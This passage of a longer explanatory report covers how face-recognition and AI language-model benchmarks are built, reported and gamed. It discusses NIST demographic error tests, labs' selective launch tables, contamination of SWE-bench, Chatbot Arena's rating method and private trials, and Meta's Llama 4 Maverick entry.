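Raji, Gebru and colleagues also doubt that gender classification was the best task to fix. The programs offer only two labels, which leaves out non-binary people, and even a correct label can be used to harm someone. In the search for more varied training pictures, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

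### Bills, bans and sales to the police

Politicians and campaigners soon used the audit in arguments about police surveillance. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to three federal agencies, and Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. According to *Saving Face*, several US bills and their accompanying memos recommended making audits such as Gender Shades, along with government benchmarks, a condition for approving face software or for suspending its use. *Saving Face*, which Buolamwini and Gebru wrote with others, warns against this because a good score on one narrow task doesn't make a product safe to use.

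San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville were among the first cities to restrict or ban facial recognition. They acted during a national American Civil Liberties Union campaign against police surveillance, so the audit was one of several arguments for these measures.

The companies made their largest decisions in June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. All three had faced public criticism over their error rates, but by then Microsoft and Amazon had nearly eliminated the gap the auditors measured, so the protests are a more likely immediate cause than the scores. At most, the audit had helped make the subject familiar to the people pressing the companies.

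### From gender to identity

Police forces and border guards mostly want to identify people, a task Gender Shades did not test. A face recognition program turns two photographs into lists of numbers, compares the lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. In a criminal investigation, a false positive can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

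The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests these programs for any developer that submits one. In 2015 it reported that programs judged women's gender less accurately than men's, but Buolamwini and Gebru note that the pictures it used came from ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean. In December 2019 NIST published its first large comparison of recognition errors by sex, age and origin, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019).

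They said that studies of gender classification were part of their motive, but they objected that people had widely used those studies to condemn face recognition, which the studies did not examine.

The researchers ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. With good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several Chinese programs did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training pictures are a cause. For some of the most accurate programs that search a whole database, the researchers could not detect a difference in false positives between groups.

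Both sides of the argument could quote the NIST results. Harwell (2019), in *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems*, reported in the Washington Post that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stressed that six suppliers had achieved undetectable differences between demographic groups. Each account is accurate about some of the 189 programs, so a buyer needs to know which program is on offer.

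Buyers can now compare error rates across demographic groups in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which lists, for each program that compares pairs of photographs, the false match rates of the best and worst groups and the ratio between them. Large differences remain. In NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), an example program that searches a database produces false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women. Part of this difference arises because the database includes 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances of a wrong match. If false positives rise in proportion to those numbers, the database accounts for a factor of about 3.4, and a factor of about 60 remains.

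In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) described broad and lasting gains in accuracy but listed demographic differences among the caveats. For one program, the chance of a false match between two men aged 20 to 35 ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on where they were born, about a fifteenfold difference.

Vendors do advertise such results. Rank One broke down its NIST scores by group in 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics*. Two years later, Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported the French company's claim to be the fairest of the 100 most accurate entries. In *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, Paravision claims the world's lowest false match rate for the group on which a program performs worst. In August 2026,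 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's database search test and placed itself in the "top tier in fairness" for false positives. Companies choose which figures to advertise, but several competitors now expect customers to care about results for the worst-served group. None of the three companies in Gender Shades published that figure in 2017.

According to Grother's slides, NIST's benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement. A program's score is also little guide to how the police will use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.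 The same article reports that federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The regulators judged errors in use rather than a benchmark score, citing higher rates of false positives in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

NIST has also begun publishing results for age estimation, the task on which Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of 29 points in 2019. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between demographic groups were shrinking in the newest programs. The latest entries came from Dermalog, Innovatrics, Cognitec and Entrust, so they can't be used to check whether Microsoft or Amazon closed their gaps.

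## The benchmark tables in model announcements

Labs that release language models mostly measure their own scores, whereas companies that sell face recognition can advertise scores measured by a government agency. A lab's launch post usually includes a table that compares the new model with its rivals on a list of benchmarks. The figures are almost always accurate, but the lab decides which tests to show, which version of each rival to include, how to ask the questions and how many attempts to allow. Any of these choices can change which model ranks first.

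### How a lab fills in the table

A lab has dozens of benchmarks to choose from. If two equally able models took 20 tests, each would come first on about half, so either lab could publish an accurate ten-row table in which its own model wins every row. Publishing only the favourable results is called selective reporting, and it is hard for outsiders to prove. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan noticed in July 2024 that OpenAI's post about GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used to launch Claude 3 Opus. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the other four.

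The choice of rival model can matter as much. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus's scores with those OpenAI had published for the first GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. When Chan put GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the table, they were higher than Opus's on more than half of the benchmarks for which both models had results. Chan didn't think Anthropic had meant to deceive anyone. Anthropic had mentioned in a footnote that other researchers had measured higher scores for GPT-4, and OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new results. Chan had also used both products and thought Claude 3 was slightly better.

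Labs also differ in how they ask the questions. A tester can show the model a few solved examples first, or ask it to write out its reasoning before it answers. The second technique, called chain of thought, usually raises scores. In the GPT-4o table, OpenAI used chain of thought on one test for its new model but not for the other models. GPT-4o scored 88.7% with it, 1.9 points ahead of Opus, and 87.2% without it, 0.4 points ahead. The caption disclosed the technique but didn't make clear that the rival models hadn't used it.

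A lab can have its model answer each benchmark question many times and score only the most common answer, whereas most people who use a chatbot ask once.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

Google combined several of these choices in *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), which announced a family of models meant to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 6 December 2023. The most prominent score was on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2020 benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. By late 2023, labs rarely launched a leading model without reporting its MMLU score.

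Google's web page for its Gemini models listed MMLU scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the largest model, 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4. Google noted in a footnote that the tests of earlier models had used different prompting techniques. According to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), GPT-4 was given five solved examples and then answered each question once, while Gemini answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google counted the shared answer. Otherwise, it used the answer the model rated most likely without any written reasoning.

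Suppose the rule requires 20 matching answers (an invented number). If 25 attempts give C, the model's answer is C. If 12 give C, 11 give A and 9 give B, no answer reaches 20, so the model's immediate answer counts instead.

| How the models answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Likeliest answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
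| 32 attempts with the agreement rule | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini by 2.75 |
| Google's web page (32 attempts for Gemini, one answer for GPT-4) | 90.0% | 86.4% | Gemini by 3.6 |

The agreement rule added six points to Gemini's score and three to GPT-4's, which reversed their order. Neither result is wrong. A company that could afford to run every question 32 times might well have preferred Gemini, but someone who asked once and wanted an immediate answer had no reason to prefer it on this evidence.

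The claim that Gemini beat human experts was weaker. Its score was 0.24 points above the expert figure, about as much as chance typically shifts a score of 90% on 16,000 questions. When it gave a single answer per question, it scored about six points below the experts. The models may also have memorized some of MMLU's questions, which had been public for three years. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time, well above chance.

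The technical report repeats the pattern with MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images. It describes a lead of more than five points over the image-reading version of GPT-4, but this compares Gemini's majority answer from 32 attempts (62.4%) with a single attempt by GPT-4 (56.8%). With one attempt each, Gemini led by 2.6 points overall and in four of the six subject areas instead of five.

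To its credit, Google published all of these figures in its own report. The report also shows Gemini losing to GPT-4 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 87.8% to GPT-4's 95.3%. Google had found that brief extra training on web pages related to the test raised Gemini's score to 96.0%, but it left that score out of the comparison. Readers of the whole table could see that the two models' results were close.

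Few news readers would have seen the whole table. Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* reproduced Google's chart and quoted a Google vice-president about the model outperforming human experts, though its headline added "at least according to Google". Bathgate's *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race* had a headline stating that the model outperformed GPT-4. Coverage that follows a company's announcement this closely is only weak evidence that the press treats MMLU as a measure of quality.

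### Few tests in common

Readers could check Google's comparison because both labs had reported MMLU scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines how often labs report results on the same benchmarks. It records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers (seven American or European, four Chinese) released in 2025. The dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks from the 112 releases that mentioned any.

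Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. A reader who wants to compare two labs on such a test has a score for only one of them. The most popular benchmark, the 2025 edition of the American school mathematics competition AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

These percentages probably overstate the problem a little. They give an obscure test the same weight as a famous one, and labs had little time to adopt benchmarks published late in 2025. Some overlap also remains on the tests that matter most, since 74.5% of announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge. But labs sometimes present the same test as measuring different things. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, and only 53.7% of the announcements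 that used it presented it that way. Several labs listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once used it to show "cost-efficient intelligence".

Baack and colleagues also looked at who wrote the benchmarks:

| Where the benchmarks' authors work | All benchmarks | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Universities | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Non-profit organisations | 10.1% | 6.8% |
| Government | 0.4% | 0.1% |

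Industry accounted for 64.5% of the 2025 benchmarks that Western labs used. Developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these. A lab's own benchmark can be good, and labs know better than most which abilities are hard to test. But the lab chooses the tasks, knows them before anyone else does, and can decide whether to publish after seeing the scores. Rivals have little reason to report scores on a competitor's benchmark, so these benchmarks tend to add rows to the table that only one company fills in.

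Labs don't seem to stop using a benchmark when faults are found in it. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was the ninth most popular benchmark of the year. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 came after that report. Wohnig and colleagues also object that the exam's organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage and makes later models, including the new ones that labs present in launch posts, look better by comparison.

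(None of the 231 benchmarks tested for safety problems, which labs usually leave to system cards.)

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can repair real software, was one of the tests that did come into common use. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from 12 open-source projects written in Python. For each task, the model gets a user's description of a fault and the project's code as it stood before a human fixed it. The model edits the code without ever seeing the automatic checks used to grade it. Some of these checks failed before the human repair and test whether the fault is fixed, while the rest already passed and test whether the edit has broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if the code passes all of them.

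Many of the tasks in SWE-bench were unfair. One required the repaired program to show an exact warning message, although the task description never mentioned a warning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them. On 13 August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's original researchers published 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the full set. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

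Other labs quickly adopted the new version. Baack and colleagues rank it seventh among all benchmarks in 2025, and fourth when they count only models that the public can't download. Scores also rose, but in the six months before February 2026 the best result went only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other labs to stop as well. Its engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve reliably in 64 runs, and found that 82 of them (59.4%) were badly flawed. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, so the leading models could legitimately gain less than three more points.

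The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Passing the hidden tests for one of them required a setting that the task description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that contamination was likely, because the tasks came from public websites that labs use for training.

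OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. According to the software company Tessl, researchers at the data company Scale AI had designed it to resist contamination, with 1,865 longer tasks, some of them withheld from the public. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some had checks so loose that an incomplete repair could pass, while for others the model must have guessed or remembered what the checks required.

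OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it was judging, which is some reason to suspect its motives. But the first example of contamination it gave was from its own model, and an outsider reached a similar view of the replacement benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

The second time, OpenAI named no successor and instead asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the same pace elsewhere, with models saturating tests within months that their makers had expected to stay hard for years. A buyer who learns to read one benchmark may therefore find it missing from the next round of announcements.

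### Whom the tables persuade

Labs behave as though high scores are worth having. Wohnig and colleagues mention reports that companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to come first on ARC-AGI, a well-known AI benchmark. The scores' effect on customers is less clear.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Academic researchers generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of progress in their field. People who built products or worked on policy were willing to compare models with them, but often found them inadequate for real decisions. A low score could stop a company from using a model, but a high score wasn't enough to justify using it. Many of these users ran further tests or wrote their own because the public tasks seemed too different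 from the work they had in mind.

If that is typical, a good launch table can get a model considered but is not enough to get it chosen. A lab would then have good reason to avoid a bad score on a well-known test, but much less reason to push a good score slightly higher. The interviews are weak evidence for such a general claim, though. All 19 people interviewed were in the United States, they spoke in September 2024, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. Their jobs also involved thinking about benchmarks. An office manager choosing a chatbot for 30 staff may have no tests of their own to rely on.

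Investors are another audience for benchmark tables, but Dave and colleagues assumed the link between scores and funding in their simulation, so it isn't evidence of how real investors behave.

Readers need to know how large a lead has to be before it is meaningful, and benchmark makers seldom tell them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) summarises the review of 445 benchmarks that found many of them poorly defined. Only 16% of the studies behind those benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. That figure describes research papers, not labs' launch posts, but a lab that adopts a benchmark can easily also adopt the practice of comparing scores without statistical methods.

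SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a model with a true success rate of 80% would typically score about 1.8 points above or below that by chance. A one-point lead is five tasks. Testing both models on the same tasks removes some of the noise, since a lucky selection of easy tasks helps both, but a lead that small would still be poor grounds for choosing a supplier. Chan reached much the same conclusion about MMLU, where Opus had led the original GPT-4 by 86.8% to 86.4%. Wider gaps deserve more attention, such as the one on a graduate-level science test, where Opus scored about 50% to GPT-4's 36%.

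### Would private tests help?

After problems with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more benchmarks that experts write privately. This is sensible, but Dave and colleagues used their simulation to show how it could go wrong.

One simulation compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all 13 were private. The gap for each benchmark was the published score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that test, so a positive gap means the score was higher than those customers' satisfaction. In runs where language models played the managers, investors and regulators, private tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. In a version where the companies followed fixed rules, the gap narrowed on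 nine benchmarks.

The gap widens because the hidden questions don't weight skills the way the test is supposed to. For example, a simplified medical benchmark should give 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, so a model with 60 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning should score 67. If the hidden questions weight the two equally, it scores 70. Its medical knowledge hasn't improved and doctors are no happier with it, so the gap has grown by three points. The same change would lower the score of a model that is weaker at reasoning than at knowledge. In the simulation, labs had spent years' worth of effort on reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so hidden questions that favored reasoning inflated their scores.

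When Dave and colleagues kept the tests private but gave the hidden questions the same weights as the public ones, the stable pattern disappeared. This supports their explanation, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on how they defined privacy. They chose the size of the mismatch and the direction in which each benchmark would lean, and did not check whether real private tests lean this way. They also included memorised answers in the same adjustment instead of modelling them separately. The list of three can change too, since the clinical and legal benchmarks never widened in the rule-based runs if the simulated market started with a test of specialist knowledge.

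Private tests also have a more practical drawback. Wohnig and colleagues, who are promoting their own testing platform, object that secrecy gives the owner sole control over the questions, the scoring and who may take part. The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible because its author could read the tasks. If a private benchmark contained as many broken tasks, only its owner could find them.

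## Chatbot Arena and the contest for first place

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in April 2023, ranks chatbots without a fixed set of test questions. Its visitors write the questions and judge the answers. A fixed set can leak into training data if it is public, and if it is private, only its owner can check it for faults. Within two years the site's leaderboard had become the best-known ranking of chatbots, and some labs were privately trying out many versions of a model to reach a higher position on it.

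### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any request and sees two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can keep chatting before voting for either model, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name cannot sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, also filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker by name. They explain that they ask visitors to compare answers instead of scoring them because so many strangers would never apply the same scoring standard.

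Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating and predicts from the difference between two ratings how often one will beat the other. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, a model that leads another by d points wins a share P of their comparisons:

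P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 20 points, the exponent is −0.05 and the expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^−0.05), or about 0.53, so the leader wins roughly 53 comparisons in 100. The site's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes.

| Lead in points | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula also ranks models that have never been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A would win 76% of comparisons with C. This works only if voters keep asking similar things. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that the site retired early therefore kept a rating based on mostly English requests. In their simulation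 of four models, withdrawing one before the questions changed altered the final order.

Chance also affects every rating, and the site publishes a margin of error with each one. In Chiang and colleagues' method, a model drops one place only for each rival whose rating is clearly higher even allowing for both margins, so several models can share first place.

### Who quotes the ranking

By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Two years later its operator, then called LMArena, reported 50 million votes.

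The top-ranked model could change within days. Singh and colleagues record that a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November and another Google model a day later. On 4 March 2025, models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI both reached the top. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models. Because these companies are rivals, their use of the same leaderboard is fairly strong evidence that it is recognised.

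Journalists use the ranking in much the same way. In its headline for *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*, Beebom added that the new models beat GPT-4o and Grok 3 "in LMArena". Meta had supplied that score, but its announcement contained many other benchmark results that the technology site could have chosen instead. Singh and colleagues also point to a February 2025 Bloomberg story that took its news from the leaderboard rather than from a launch post. In the headline, Bloomberg credited Chatbot Arena with announcing the arrival of the Chinese lab DeepSeek before DeepSeek "blew up".

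The evidence that investors rely on the ranking is thinner. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes it as influencing "funding, launches, and PR cycles", but this general remark doesn't document a case of a fund choosing a lab by its rank. There is a clearer example among safety groups. The AI Safety Index, a report card on AI companies, has used Arena rankings to help choose which companies to grade.

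### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place with 1417 points, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta highlighted the score in its press release. Developers could download Maverick and build on it, so the result suggested that a freely available model had nearly caught up with the best closed ones.

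Over the weekend, AI researchers read Meta's documentation more closely. Meta had disclosed in the small print that its entry was an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The public could not download that version. Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. But Meta had not pointed out that the score came from a different model from the one it was releasing.

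Two days after the launch, LMArena said in a statement that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. By 11 April that version was in 32nd place. According to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, it finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

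A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

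Willison had been impressed by the second-place ranking, but he told The Verge that the score was now "completely worthless to me", because nobody outside Meta could use the model that had earned it. This is an unusually clear case of a lab improving its score without improving its product. A developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have got a model that voters placed 30 positions lower.

### What voters reward

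The Decoder found, in the comparisons that LMArena published, that the experimental version won with answers that were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Beebom's reviewer read the results and was baffled that voters kept preferring answers that were wordy and often wrong (*Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*).

That is one journalist's impression of one model's answers, and Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so accuracy clearly affects the votes. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, and then they can judge the reply's tone and layout much more easily than its facts. If a friendlier style won 60% of comparisons between equally accurate answers, it would give a model a lead of about 70 points, more than three times the 20-point lead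 in the example above.

Arena also publishes ratings adjusted for style, which treat an answer's length and formatting as separate influences on the vote. This adjustment can only cover features that software can count. Correcting for flattery or confidently stated guesses, for example, would be harder.

Scores also depend on who votes. Singh and colleagues say the site's users lean towards software developers, who ask puzzles, mathematics problems and trick questions such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". They cite a count that found dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer in one set of 33,000 conversations. The site also capped requests at 12,000 characters, so nobody could ask for a summary of a long contract. A high rating shows that these users liked a model's answers to these requests, and a law firm or a hospital would need other evidence that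 the model suits its work.

### Twenty-seven private trials

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, Singh and colleagues published a study of the leaderboard covering two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of them worked for Cohere, a lab whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this. Cohere's experience with the leaderboard had prompted the study. In November 2024 the company asked the organisers why one of its models appeared so seldom, and learned that some developers were testing several versions in private.

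To find out how common this was, the researchers collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models in them to their makers. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten and the start-up Reka one. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. A developer could try any number of versions and publish only the score of its favourite.

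Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Imagine giving 27 people a fair coin and having each toss it 1,000 times. The luckiest will typically get about 532 heads. On the leaderboard, a model that wins 53.2% of comparisons against its equals gains about 22 points. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in one score, is about 11 points with 1,000 votes, and the best of 27 scores lies on average about two standard errors above the true value. With 3,000 votes for each version, the bonus falls to about 13 points. (Baidu's repeated submissions to the ImageNet server exploited the same effect, but they broke that contest's rules.)

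Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Luck of this size cannot explain Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. The special tuning probably caused most of that drop. Such luck matters more in close contests like those of November 2024, when a lead of 10 or 20 points could decide which lab announced first place.

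Private trials also give developers more data, because a developer that runs its own model for the site receives every request visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a small model, replacing none, 30% or 70% of the usual training examples with examples from the site. They then compared each copy with a Meta model on 500 difficult requests from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

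| Share of training examples from the site | Comparisons won against Meta's model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies trained on the site's data became much better at answering its visitors' requests but slightly worse on MMLU, the test of academic subjects. One would expect the same pattern in a model trained for the leaderboard, but the experiment doesn't show that any lab trained a model this way.

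### Arena's reply and the new rules

Arena, as the company is now called, disputed much of this. It objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. That objection is fair, though Singh and colleagues report that rankings on this set closely match those on the site. Arena also said that open models received 40.9% of the data, not 8.8% as claimed. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. With downloadable models added, Singh and colleagues' own total is 38.6%.

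Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. The arithmetic supports this, but a developer that can keep the better of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

Arena had a stronger case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues had simulated the effect of private testing, and Arena pointed out that the result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen themselves. Their paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimated a gain of around 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The coin-tossing arithmetic gives about 14, so Arena's figure looks roughly right for luck alone.

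Arena added that the error disappears as new votes arrive. How fast depends on whether it keeps counting the old votes. If it rated the released model only on votes cast after the developer chose it, the error would disappear immediately, because luck in the old votes doesn't affect the new ones. If it pools old and new votes, the error shrinks gradually. A 22-point bonus from 1,000 test votes would shrink to 11 points after 1,000 new votes and to about 2 after 9,000, by which time the press would usually have covered the launch.

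Real versions differ in quality, and fresh votes don't remove the advantage of having picked the one voters like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for someone who wants the most pleasing chatbot, but less reassuring for someone comparing labs, because a lab that enters one version competes against the best of another lab's 27. Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

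Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time, but Arena did neither. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explicitly allow developers to test several versions before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a model. If a developer releases a model tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes, but doesn't specify how many.

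A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule would have applied to Maverick. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without notice to their makers, while the site officially listed 47 as retired.

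### A company paid by the labs it ranks

The site's founders turned it into a company in April 2025, the same month as the Llama 4 affair. Anastasios Angelopoulos is chief executive, Wei-Lin Chiang runs its technology, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, is chairman. The privately held company's backers include the University of California's investment arm. It raised $100 million in its first round and $150 million in January 2026, the latter at a valuation of $1.7 billion. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla led another round in October, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

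Visitors still vote for free. Arena earns its income from detailed analyses of how models perform with its users, which it has sold to labs and other businesses since September 2025. Labs can use these analyses to learn what pleases the people whose votes rank their models. By June 2026 sales were running at $100 million a year, although The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur. Angelopoulos said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that hire people to rate answers so that labs can refine their models.

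This does not show that anyone can buy a higher rank. Voters don't know which models they are judging, and Arena has published its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can check some of the calculations. But Arena decides how often each model appears and how many private trials to accept, and the labs with the most models to test are likely to be among its best customers.

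## METR's time horizon in the press and in policy

METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, gives its best-known results in minutes and hours of human work. Readers can understand these without knowing any other model's score, whereas an Arena rating of 1417 means little without a rival's rating for comparison. The familiar units have helped METR's chart of AI progress spread far beyond specialists, but have also made it easy to misread.

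### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.) introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, regardless of how long the model takes.

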